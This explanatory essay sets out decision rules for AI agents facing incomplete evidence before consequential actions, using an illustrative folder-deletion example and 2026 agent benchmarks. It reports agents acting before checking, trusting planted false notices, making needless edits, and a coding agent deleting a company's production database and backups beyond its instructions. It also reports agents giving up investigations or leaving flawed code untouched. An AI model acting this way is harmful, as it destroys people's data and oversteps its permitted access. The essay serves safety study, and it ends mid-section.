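# Choosing actions that are safe under every plausible reading of the evidence

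## One proposed action, several readings of the evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model calls tools that search files, send messages, issue refunds or update records. Many of these calls only fetch information. Others change something outside the conversation, and Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) call these consequential actions in *From Evidence to Action*. Before taking one, an agent needs reason to think that no serious harm will follow, but its evidence is often incomplete. For example, a folder may have changed use since the agent's note about it was written, or a permission may have expired. The evidence then fits several states of the world, and the action is harmless in some of them and harmful in others. Whoever builds the agent needs a rule for deciding when the action may go ahead.

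A small case is enough to make the rules disagree. An agent has the task of deleting temporary files and then sending a completion note; the case adapts one that Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, work through. According to the agent's stored notes, the folder is disposable and a certain operations address is the approved recipient. A directory listing shows recent files in the folder. It does not show whether the path has become a symbolic link (an entry that leads on to some other location), and nobody has confirmed the recipient record lately. Three readings fit this evidence:

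- R1: the folder is still temporary and the recipient is valid.
- R2: the folder is now shared, and other people keep results in it. The recipient is valid.
- R3: the folder is still temporary, but the recipient record is out of date.

Suppose the three readings have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. These figures and the payoffs for the folder, which are in arbitrary units, are made up for illustration.

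| | R1 (0.90) | R2 (0.07) | R3 (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | +10 | −1000 | +10 |
| Move them reversibly | +8 | −5 | +8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversible move puts the files in a holding area from which anyone can restore them. Its payoff is slightly lower than deletion's because the files still take up space, and in R2 it causes some loss because colleagues have to fetch their results back. A loss above 10 counts as unsafe, so deletion is unsafe only in R2 and the move is safe in every reading. The completion note can be classified without payoffs. Sending it is unsafe in R3, where it would reach the wrong person, and safe in R1 and R2.

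Two yes-or-no questions (is the folder shared, is the recipient current) allow four combinations. The example omits the one in which the folder is shared and the recipient is not current. Adding it would not change which actions are safe under every reading, provided the move is harmless there too, because R2 already rules out deletion and R3 already rules out sending.

### The terms and the certification rule

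The agent's evidence is all the information it has when it decides: stored notes, current observations, recent tool results, and the policies and permissions that apply to it. A reading is one full answer to the safety-relevant questions that the evidence leaves open. Papers in this area also use the terms "world", "state", "label" or "theory". Considering only safety-relevant questions keeps the number of readings manageable. For example, the agent may not know what is in a thousand unrelated files, but this creates no new readings if their contents don't affect which actions are safe. Readings are possible in the epistemic sense: each may be true for all the agent knows, even though the folder is actually in only one condition.

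The plausible set, W, contains the readings that the agent has not ruled out and must still consider. Whether an action looks safe can depend on the standard for ruling readings out. An agent that ignored every reading with a probability below 5% would drop R3 and see no problem with sending the note, even though the note would still go astray three times in a hundred.

The safety map is the function that gives, for each reading r, the set Γ(r) of actions that are safe in it. In the example:

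- Γ(R1) = {delete, move, send}
- Γ(R2) = {move, send}
- Γ(R3) = {delete, move}

Doing nothing is safe under every reading, so it would pass any safety test. The payoff table includes it for comparison, but it does not count here as a proposed action.

With these pieces the certification rule takes one line:

a is certified ⇔ a ∈ Γ(r) for every r ∈ W

An action passes if and only if it is safe under every reading in the plausible set W. If W holds all three readings, the reversible move passes, but deletion fails because it is unsafe under R2, and sending fails because it is unsafe under R3. The rule itself doesn't use probabilities. They may help decide which readings belong in W, but once R2 is included, deletion fails whether R2's probability is 0.07 or 0.001.

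The rule also applies to actions one at a time, so it matters how finely the agent divides its work. If "clean up and report" is a single action and the clean-up is a deletion, it is safe only in R1. If the agent treats cleaning up and reporting as separate actions, each has its own obstacles, and the agent can resolve those for one action without resolving those for the other. The report still depends partly on the clean-up, because the agent can't report a completed deletion until the deletion is done, and if it has only moved the files, it should report a move. Lin and colleagues include this kind of dependence in their tests of longer tasks, where a later action may start only once earlier ones have produced the results it needs.

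When the rule blocks the agent's preferred action, the agent can try a probe, a low-risk step meant to rule out some readings. It might check a file's metadata, do a dry run or ask a person. If no action is certified and no worthwhile probe remains, the agent turns to a fallback. It may defer (wait for evidence that is likely to arrive), escalate (hand the decision to someone with more authority) or abstain.

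### What a probe does to the probabilities

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that A holds once B is taken as true: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). A prior is the probability of a reading before some piece of evidence comes in, and a posterior is its probability afterwards. Both words are relative to the evidence in question. The figure of 0.90 for R1 is a posterior with respect to the notes and the directory listing, and a prior with respect to whatever the agent checks next. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a result e,

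P(r | e) = P(e | r) · P(r) / Σ P(e | r′) · P(r′),

where the sum runs over all the readings.

Suppose the agent checks who owns the folder and whether the path is a link, and finds no sign that the folder is shared. If the check never misses a shared folder, the probability of R2 drops to zero, R1 rises to 0.90 / 0.93, or about 0.968, and R3 rises to about 0.032. R2 leaves the plausible set, so deletion passes. Sending remains blocked because the check has no bearing on the recipient.

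Real checks are seldom that good. Suppose this one misses one shared folder in twenty and always comes back clean for an unshared folder. The three products are then 0.90, 0.0035 and 0.03, and R2 keeps a posterior of about 0.0037. Bayes' rule gives this posterior but doesn't determine whether it is low enough to rule R2 out, so the standard for membership of W has to come from somewhere else.

The choice of probe matters as much as its accuracy. Looking the recipient up in a current directory would separate R1 from R3 but would not help with the question of deletion. As Akewar and Ranjan remark, a generic "are you sure?" may settle neither point. The user who answers may be relying on the same old information as the agent.

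### What agents do now

One might suppose that capable agents already look before they act. The test results are mixed at best. Lin and colleagues built 656 cases in synthetic environments, among them customer service, infrastructure and healthcare operations, and ran ten pairings of a model with a harness (the software that lets a model operate as an agent). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models. Their standard for a supported action has the same shape as the certification rule, with requirements in place of readings:

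Supported(a) ⇔ every requirement in R(a) is established before a

Here R(a) is the list of facts the action depends on, such as the identity of a charge and whether it is eligible for a refund. If the list is complete, establishing every fact on it rules out every reading in which the action is unsafe, so the two rules are nearly equivalent.

In tasks that called for exactly one action, the agents that acted did so before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of episodes, depending on the pairing. These figures don't measure harm, because an agent can refund the right charge without having checked that it is the right one. The benchmark deliberately counts that as a failure. Agents rarely had trouble carrying out the action once the evidence was complete, and nine of the ten pairings then succeeded in at least 93.2% of their attempts.

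In a further experiment, closer to the folder example, the same group took 43 of the single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could no longer rule out a reading in which the action was wrong. Three pairings, built on smaller or cheaper models than the two named above, still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the episodes they completed. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. The models do seem able to tell a good action from a bad one when that is their only task. Three pairings that only had to judge whether to allow, block or defer a fixed action were right at least 95% of the time, but they completed at most 52% of the same cases when they had to gather the evidence themselves.

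*ACCORD* (2026) analyzes a small sample of failures by an agent running GPT-5-mini, 30 on each of two benchmarks. In 8 failures on the first benchmark and 11 on the second, the agent acted without ever getting the information it needed. Sometimes it had found the relevant document but assumed its format without opening it. In another case, the user asked for a payment card to be removed across several applications. The agent deleted the card in one and assumed that no other application stored it. The evidence never ruled out the reading that the card was also stored elsewhere, and a probe to check would have taken very little effort.

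R2 has a close counterpart outside the laboratory. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, on April 24, 2026. Some of the firms could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply, which appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. According to that explanation, the agent guessed that deleting a storage volume would affect only the staging environment, which is used for testing, and did not check whether other environments shared the volume. The account is Crane's own, and an explanation that a model writes afterwards on request is weak evidence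 of what produced the action. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered, but the agent had still made a destructive call without settling whether the volume was shared, which reading the metadata might have shown.

### Three kinds of doubt

The PocketOS deletion involved more than one kind of ignorance, and each kind needs a different check. One kind concerns the present state of the world, such as whether other environments shared the volume. R1 and R2 also differ about the present state of the world. An agent can resolve this kind of ignorance by looking, if that is possible and easy.

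Doubt about how the world works is different because it can remain even when the present state is fully known. In such cases, the readings differ about what an action does. Railway, the platform that hosted PocketOS's data, kept volume-level backups inside the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Financial Express describes this as a detail deep in the documentation. An agent could have known exactly which volume it was deleting and still been wrong about what would be lost. Inspecting the volume more closely would not have helped, but reading the documentation or testing the command on a volume nobody needed might have.

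The agent's own records may also be unreliable. Notes go out of date, someone may plant a false one, and a summary may omit something important. R3 is a mild example, in which a record was once correct but no longer is, and checking a current directory resolves the doubt. Doubt about what the agent has already done or been told is harder to resolve, because a check that relies on the same notes is subject to the same errors.

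*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measured how readily four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, follow a stale record. When an outdated note was the only information available, the models followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. Each test was a choice among three options and nothing in the prompt contradicted the note, so these rates are weaker evidence of a fault than they may seem.

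The more worrying result comes from tests where the prompt also contained the correct current value. The three larger models almost completely ignored a plain stale note, but they followed it far more often when it looked more plausible, for instance when it had a later date than the correct entry. A date one day later was enough to cause the jump, and at the strongest setting the largest model followed the stale note every time. These are small models, and the "current" value was static text rather than the result of a live tool call, so the percentages should not be applied to the agents that companies deploy today. The tests do show that a record can be wrong even when it has the features of good evidence, especially a recent date. The 0.03 for R3 may itself be based on such features.

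### Three positions

There are three positions on what the agent should do with the folder and the note. The first is to trust the best reading and act as though R1, which the evidence supports most, were true. The second is to weigh all the readings by multiplying an action's payoff in each reading by that reading's probability, adding the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. The third is to take only actions that are safe in every plausible reading, so the agent holds off on deletion until R2 is no longer plausible and on the note until R3 is no longer plausible.

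## Acting on the best-supported reading

An agent that trusts the best reading picks

r* = argmax P(r | e),

the reading with the highest probability given the evidence e, and takes the action with the highest payoff in r*. The other readings have no further influence. In the folder example r* is R1, so the agent deletes the files and sends the note.

People do much of their routine work by acting on the best-supported reading, and one good reason is that it takes little effort. Ten open yes-or-no questions allow up to 1,024 combinations of answers, and an agent that considers every reading may have to examine its action under each of them. An agent that needs only the best reading can answer the ten questions one at a time (as long as the answers don't depend on one another) and examine its action once.

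The decision is also easy to audit. The agent logs a plain statement, such as "the folder is temporary", with the evidence for it. A reviewer can check whether the statement was true and, if not, which piece of evidence caused the error. A probability of 0.90 is harder to review, because finding that one folder was shared doesn't prove the figure wrong.

An agent that settles on one reading is right most often if it picks the most probable one. Its chance of being wrong is then 1 − P(r | e), where r is that reading and e is the evidence. When the evidence is good, that chance is small, and asking the user will mostly produce the expected answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that asking before every step would add a lot of delay and little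 information. It doesn't mean that 93% of the actions were safe, since people who see many prompts may stop reading them closely.

When the agent can easily undo a mistake, acting on the best-supported reading and following the certification rule lead to the same choice. Suppose anyone could restore the folder from a full copy within a minute. Deleting the files under R2 might then cause a loss of 10 units instead of 1,000, and the agent could delete first and restore the files if a colleague complained. Programmers who use version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code, often work this way. A loss of 10 is also within the example's limit for a safe action, so the certification rule would allow deletion too.

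Acting on the best-supported reading is common enough that Akewar and Ranjan use a single-reading agent as a baseline in their simulator. Memory systems that store one conclusion per question also follow this rule by default.

### When a single estimate is enough

In some problems an agent loses nothing by ignoring its uncertainty. If the dynamics are linear, the loss is quadratic and the noise is additive, the best action is the one that would be best if the agent's mean estimate were certain to be correct. Economists and control engineers call this result certainty equivalence. The economist Herbert Simon proved a version of it in 1956, and Henri Theil gave a more general one in 1957.

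A single step is enough to see why it holds. Take an agent that keeps a queue of jobs near a target length. Let x be the current distance from the target and u the agent's adjustment. The distance afterwards is

x′ = ax + bu + w,

where a and b are constants that the agent knows, and w is random noise with mean zero and variance s, independent of x and u. The cost is qx′² + cu², where q and c are positive weights on missing the target and on the effort of adjusting. The agent doesn't know x exactly, but its evidence gives x a mean of m and a variance of v. Because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, the expected cost is

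q(am + bu)² + cu² + q(a²v + s).

All the uncertainty is in the last term, and u does not occur there. The agent can only work on the other two terms, which are the same as if it knew for certain that x = m. The best adjustment is therefore

u* = −qabm / (qb² + c).

When a, b, q and c all equal 1 and m equals 10, the best action u* is −5 whether the variance v is 1 or 100. The larger variance only adds 99 to the expected cost.

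With many steps, the argument works backwards from the last one, because the lowest achievable loss at each step is again a quadratic in the current mean plus a term that the agent's choices don't affect. The loss keeps this form because, in the standard linear case, the agent's adjustments don't affect how accurately it can estimate later values. The agent therefore gains nothing from an adjustment made only to learn something.

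The theorem's estimate is a mean, which need not be the most probable value. The two coincide for a bell curve, so an agent that trusts the best-supported reading does as well as possible in that case. But a folder is either shared or not, and no actual folder corresponds to an average of the two.

### Lopsided losses

The folder example also breaks the quadratic-cost condition, which makes the rule dangerous. In the queue example, overestimating x by 3 is as bad as underestimating it by 3. In the folder example, an agent that mistakes a temporary folder for a shared one does nothing and forgoes 10 units, while an agent that mistakes a shared folder for a temporary one deletes other people's results and loses 1,000.

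The best-reading rule does not account for this difference. It compares actions only by their payoffs in R1, where deletion earns 10 and the reversible move earns 8, so an agent following it takes a 7% chance of losing 1,000 units to gain an extra 2. The size of that chance does not affect the choice as long as R1 remains the most probable reading. If the probability of R3 stays at 0.03, the agent deletes at any probability of R2 below 0.485.

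Lopsided losses have the same effect when the unknown is a quantity. Suppose an agent reserves disk space for a job, and each missing gigabyte is 100 times as bad as each unused one. The agent should then reserve enough to suffice with probability 100/101, or about 99%, rather than the average requirement.

In long tasks, the best reading also becomes less likely to be true as the number of open questions grows. If an agent is 95% sure of each of ten independent facts, the best reading is that all ten hold, and its probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With twenty facts it is about 0.36, so the best reading is probably false, even though every other single reading is less probable.

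A defender of the rule can accept all this and restrict the rule to cases where the evidence is good and mistakes are easy to reverse. This restriction is sensible, but it requires the agent to gather the evidence before committing itself and to notice when an action would be hard to undo.

### Judging an action and preparing one

Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases, to test how well agents gather evidence before acting. In 86 cases, the agent only judges whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In 175, it should investigate and then do nothing. Another 131 require exactly one action, and the remaining 264 require two or more actions that depend on one another.

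The scoring uses a record called the Evidence Ledger. For each fact that an agent obtains, the ledger lists the interaction it came from and the entity and state it describes. If the task is to refund charge C2, an agent that looks up charge C1 and reads $49.99 has not established the amount of C2, even if both charges are $49.99. The scoring is done by a deterministic evaluator, with no language model involved. This program applies fixed rules and always gives the same verdict on the same record. It replays the episode and checks that each required fact was in place before the action, and that the action had the correct tool, target and arguments.

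The evaluator's verdicts agree closely with human ones. Reviewers examined 300 actions from the agents' episodes, 150 that the evaluator had accepted as supported by evidence and 150 that it had rejected. They disagreed with it on 3 of the accepted actions and 2 of the rejected ones.

The next table gives Lin and colleagues' results in percent, averaged over three runs. Each of the five models ran in a common harness, "Inspect", and in one associated with its own family. The judgment column covers the 86 ready-made actions, and the other columns cover the 131 single-action cases. Among episodes with an attempted action, "Acted too early" is the share in which the first attempt came before the required evidence was complete. The last column covers only episodes in which the first attempt came after it was complete.

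| Model and harness | Correct judgment | Success with one action | Acted too early | Success once evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 60.3 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 52.7 | 45.8 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2 | 47.3 | 50.4 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DSH | 96.5 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 100.0 |
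| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 58.8 | 37.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2 | 60.3 | 37.0 | 98.8 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 32.1 | 66.9 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9 | 31.3 | 46.3 | 93.2 |

Every pairing does much better at judging a ready-made action than at completing a task with one action. GLM-5.2 in ZCode ties for the best judgment score but has nearly the worst success rate. The agents lose most of their points by acting before they have the evidence or by not acting at all. As the last column shows, they seldom fail at carrying out the action.

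The gap between judging and acting needs careful interpretation because the two kinds of case differ in more than one way. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a control with equal numbers of actions to allow, block and defer, and gave the agent the proposed action in both conditions. In one condition the agent also received the evidence, and in the other it had to find the evidence itself. Of the six pairings with complete data, five still did better when they only had to judge, but four of these did so by just 5 to 13 percentage points. The fifth, Claude Opus 5 in Inspect, had a gap of 22 points, and it also gave many malformed answers when it had to investigate. GLM-5.2 in Inspect did 10 points better when it had to find the evidence itself, partly because malformed answers lowered its judgment score. In an earlier comparison, where agents also had to construct the action, the same pairing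 was 69 points worse at acting than at judging. A concrete proposal seems to help an agent see what it needs to check.

In the single-action cases, which require between six and seven separate lookups on average, an agent counts as acting early whether it omits one lookup or all of them. Many of the agents counted as early had probably done some investigating and stopped too soon.

Agents that take no action can also stop investigating too soon. When the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, agents gave up before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of episodes. They caused no harm, but they had not found out why the action was wrong. Changing the harness can replace one fault with the other. GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of all single-action episodes under ZCode and in 29% under Inspect, but under Inspect it took no action in another 37%, so its overall failure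 rate hardly changed.

### A missing record and a reassuring claim

The experiment with a missing record comes closer to a choice between readings. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its own family's harness. Withholding the record reduced the share of episodes in which the agent acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, to about half. In 65 of the 66 episodes in which an agent acted without the record, it had first queried the tool that normally supplied the record.

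For 22 of the 43 cases, Lin and colleagues also made a version in which the record was available but contradicted a condition for the action. The share of episodes with an action fell by 55 to 70 percentage points in this version, compared with 37 to 45 when the record was missing. An agent that trusts the best-supported reading would behave roughly this way, because a contradiction makes a different reading the best supported, while a missing record can leave the original reading in place.

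Another result fits this explanation less well. In another version, the record was still unavailable, but the requester said that it had already passed a check. The agents acted far less often, although one would expect this assurance to make the favorable reading more probable and so encourage action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each went from 23 actions in 43 cases to 6, and GLM-5.2 went from 20 to 10. Giving the agents the relevant tool responses in one package, without the claim, had a smaller effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then acted in 18 cases, Qwen3.8-Flash in 13 and GLM-5.2 in 14, and only the drop for Qwen3.8-Flash was statistically clear.

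Lin and colleagues did not test why the claim had this effect. It may have made the agents notice a gap they would otherwise have overlooked. Or the models may have learned to be suspicious when a user vouches for something that the tools can't confirm. This suspicion could even be good Bayesian reasoning, if people who say such things are often mistaken or trying to get around a check. The evidence is limited to 43 cases and three pairings, and an agent that holds back may not understand what is missing.

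These experiments cannot show which reading a model held when it acted. SafeActBench scores observable support, meaning whether the task description and tool results established the required facts before the agent acted. Suppose an agent issues a refund without checking that the charge is eligible. It may have considered the question and judged that the charge was probably eligible, or it may never have considered the question. Its tool calls would be the same in both cases, but the fixes would differ, because a better rule for choosing between readings would not help an agent that considered only one.

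### When the wrong reading looks best

The missing record left a gap in the evidence, but evidence can also favor a false reading. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents EnvTrustBench, a test that includes such situations. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to an address. The agent then finds a notice that a newer address has replaced it. The agent could learn by checking that the notice is false, but it sends the report to the new address.

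EnvTrustBench has 55 cases from 11 scenarios, each with a false path and an accessible way to discover the truth. In 3,850 scored runs across 14 combinations of model and harness, the agent ended up on the false path 3,206 times (83.3%). The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, did so in 55.3% of its runs. In one scenario, which resembles the folder example, the agent has to decide whether to clean up a workspace, and failure rates ranged from 52% to 100%.

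These rates are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Sheng and colleagues describe the cases as stress tests and used the results of each round to design the next, which may have favored cases that agents fail. In the database migration scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code never took the false path. In the run that the group examined closely, the agent read a downloaded script before running it and saw that it would overwrite the migration decision. It then checked the current records to find out which source had authority. After these two quick checks, the best-supported reading was also the true one.

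Agents sometimes act even when their own findings favor doing nothing, which trust in the best-supported reading cannot explain. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. The agents had a working setup and the full code history, in which the latest change was the fix. Across five models, they made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Often they had never tried to reproduce the bug. In other cases they had found that it was gone and edited the code anyway.

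Agents correctly left the code alone much more often when Gloaguen and colleagues told them to reproduce the problem first and then either fix it or, if there was nothing to fix, abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. An instruction to reproduce the problem, without the permission to abstain, had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate and reduced GPT-5.4 mini's to 47.5%. The improvement apparently depended on telling the agents that doing nothing could count as success.

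The same instruction did harm where the code still needed work. In 150 further tasks, the code contained an earlier repair that was wrong or incomplete. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 81.3% of these tasks, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6%, up from 77.3%. So the instruction made the agents more willing to stop, but no better at telling a finished repair from an unfinished one.

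A useful test therefore has to penalize needless inaction as well as needless action. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) uses matched pairs of situations in which the same action is permissible in one and prohibited in the other. The agent can't tell them apart with its ordinary tools, but in one version of the test it can query an independent audit source. It gets full credit only if it obtains the evidence, then completes the task when the action is permissible and holds back when it is prohibited.

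*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses pairs of tasks, 263 in all. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask about a slightly altered copy. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no complete pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of the altered copies.

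Conflicting evidence was the hardest category. In one task, a file's metadata gives 2024 as the approved version of a policy document, while the official registry gives 2025. An agent should report the conflict, since it can't tell which entry is correct. On average, the models handled both the unaltered and the altered task correctly in only 28% of pairs, and none exceeded 40%. They completed the unaltered tasks far more often, so they mostly failed by continuing when they should have stopped. These models are older than the strongest ones in SafeActBench, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

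### Whether the action can be undone

Restricting the best-reading rule to reversible actions would only help if agents were more careful with irreversible ones. Liu and colleagues' tasks allow a related comparison, because about half ask the agent to change something and the rest ask only for a report. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that didn't, so they were no more careful when a mistake would alter the world. In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have abstained, it carried out the action and then declined the task in its reply. For example, an agent handling travel might cancel a flight, find no suitable replacement and report that it could not rebook.

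Ji and colleagues varied the stakes directly. Their study covers 69 kinds of routine work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. For each kind, they kept the environment and the correct action the same but changed the wording of the request. Some versions named the target exactly, while others referred to "the old one" when several objects fitted the description. Some versions placed the work on a contained development system, and others on a shared or live system where a mistake would spread and be hard to fix.

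Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the target was vague. Signs that a mistake would have wide consequences barely reduced their readiness to act. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, the agents changed something they shouldn't have or did more than the task required. Most of the requests were vague by design and the agents ran without any confirmation step, so clear requests under supervision should produce lower rates. But these conditions don't explain the weak response to the stakes as easily, because the requests themselves included the wording about consequences.

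The PocketOS deletion is one such case. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment when it met an obstacle and went ahead on its own initiative. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single call to Railway's interface did all the damage.

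Written rules did not stop the agent from guessing about the volume. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as saying that the agent broke both Cursor's instructions and the project's own. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface erased volumes without asking for confirmation, and the agent's access token had permissions beyond staging. A narrower token would probably have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent believed.

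Nobody knows what probability, if any, the model gave to the reading in which the deletion stayed within staging. That reading may well have been the most likely. Because backups existed, even someone worried about a mistake could have thought it was reversible, but the same call erased the backups. So the evidence may also leave it unclear whether an action can be undone. An agent that acts on the best-supported reading only when an action is reversible still needs another rule for deciding which actions are reversible.

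## Weighing every reading by its probability

An agent that weighs all the readings needs no separate rule for irreversible actions, because the cost of undoing a mistake is already part of the payoff. For each action a, the agent computes the expected utility

EU(a) = Σ P(r | e) · u(a, r),

where u(a, r) is the payoff of a in reading r and the sum runs over all the readings. It then takes the action with the highest total. In the folder example the totals are:

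- Delete the files: 0.90 × 10 + 0.07 × (−1000) + 0.03 × 10 = −60.7
- Move them reversibly: 0.90 × 8 + 0.07 × (−5) + 0.03 × 8 = +7.09
- Do nothing: 0

So the agent moves the files instead of deleting them. Deletion has a 93% chance of gaining 10 units and a 7% chance of losing 1,000, which gives it an expected value of −60.7 units.

If the agent is unsure whether a mistake can be reversed, it can assign probabilities to that question too. Suppose it thinks it 90% likely that a shared folder has a working backup, which would cut the loss from deletion to 10. R2 then splits into two readings, with probabilities of 0.063 (working backup) and 0.007 (no working backup), and deletion's expected utility rises to +1.67. That is better than doing nothing but still well below the move's 7.09. There was similar doubt about the PocketOS backups.

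### Winning without being best in any reading

The reversible move has the highest expected value even though it is not the best action in any of the three readings. Deletion is 2 units better than the move in R1 and R3, and doing nothing is 5 units better in R2. An agent that picks the action most likely to be best will therefore not choose the move, whatever the probabilities.

Moral philosophers have long discussed cases with this structure. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) describes miners trapped by rising floodwater in one of two equally likely shafts. Rescuers must close one of three floodgates before they can find out which shaft the men are in.

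| | Saved if the men are in shaft A | Saved if they are in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Anyone who closes gate 3 knows that closing another gate would have saved one more man. Parfit holds that the rescuers ought to close gate 3 anyway. He cites Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* for the case. Parfit distinguishes what is objectively right, given all the relevant facts, from what is subjectively right, given what the person has reason to believe. He argues that people deciding what to do should aim at subjective rightness. For someone who judges acts by their consequences, he says, this means choosing the act with the greatest expected goodness. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) quotes a later version by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, in which the rescuers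 have enough sandbags to block only one of two shafts and the second-best option is to block neither.

Frank Jackson's drug case (1991) makes the same point about a doctor. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) discusses it with payoffs from Michael Zimmerman. A patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would cure him partially, which is worth 40. Drugs A and C each have a 50% chance of curing him completely, worth 50, and a 50% chance of killing him, worth −100, so each has an expected value of −25. Giving no drug leaves him permanently ill, worth 0. The doctor should give drug B, although she knows that one of the other two drugs would do better.

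Because the odds in these cases are even, no single reading is the most likely, and the odds must be changed slightly before the cases count against trusting the best reading. If the men are in shaft A with probability 0.6, an agent that trusts the best reading closes gate 1 and saves six men on average, while gate 3 would still save nine for certain. Gate 1 is the better choice only when the probability of shaft A exceeds 0.9. Drug A beats drug B only when the chance of a complete cure exceeds 14/15, or about 93%.

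### How unlikely the bad reading has to be

The folder has a threshold of the same kind, but a far more demanding one. Let p be the probability of R2. Payoffs in R1 and R3 are identical, so it doesn't matter how those two readings divide the remaining 1 − p. The expected utilities are

EU(delete) = 10(1 − p) − 1000p = 10 − 1010p

EU(move) = 8(1 − p) − 5p = 8 − 13p

and their difference is 2 − 997p. Deletion overtakes the move when p falls below 2/997, or about 0.2%. At the other end, doing nothing becomes best when p exceeds 8/13, or about 61.5%. Between those two figures the agent should move the files, and it needs only a rough idea of p to know that.

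Near the lower threshold, the agent needs a precise estimate of R2's probability. After a clean result from the imperfect ownership check described earlier, that probability is about 0.37%, so the agent should still move the files. If the check missed one shared folder in forty instead of one in twenty, the probability after a clean result would be about 0.19%, and the agent should delete the files. Telling these two miss rates apart would take hundreds of trials on folders known to be shared. Measuring how often such folders are shared is no easier. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2% would require examining about 1,500 folders that resemble the one in question and finding none shared.

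The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the loss from deleting shared results were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.02%. Estimates of rare, large losses are often rough, so the agent may not know exactly where the threshold is or whether the probability is above or below it.

### Capping the probability of harm

A chance constraint avoids the need for payoffs. It permits an action only if the total probability of the readings in which the action is unsafe stays at or below a limit δ:

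Σ P(r | e) over all r with a ∉ Γ(r) ≤ δ

Deletion has a 7% probability of harm, sending the note 3%, and the move 0%. With a limit of 5%, the agent may send the note but may not delete. Applying the limit requires classifying a misdirected message as unsafe, but not estimating how bad it would be. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have tested a guardrail of this form that averages over theories of how the world works.

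A 5% limit on the total probability of harm differs from a rule that discards every reading below 5%. Suppose an action is unsafe in three separate readings, each with a probability of 4%. An agent that discards unlikely readings drops all three and goes ahead, while an agent using the chance constraint adds them to get 12% and rejects the action. Akewar and Ranjan object that methods which compare a single confidence score with a threshold keep no explicit list of alternatives, so the agent cannot tell which one to investigate. An agent that computes the sum reading by reading has such a list and can see which readings the risk comes from.

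The constraint does not depend on how bad the harm is. With a limit of 1% and R2 at 0.5%, deletion is permitted, and it would be even if the loss were a million units. At that probability, an agent that maximizes expected utility would move the files even with the original loss of 1,000, because moving them has an expected utility of 7.94 and deleting them has 4.95. One remedy is to apply the limit first and then choose the permitted action with the highest expected utility.

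Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk either. An agent that takes 100 independent actions, each with a 1% chance of harm, has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once.

### Consistency and Savage's axioms

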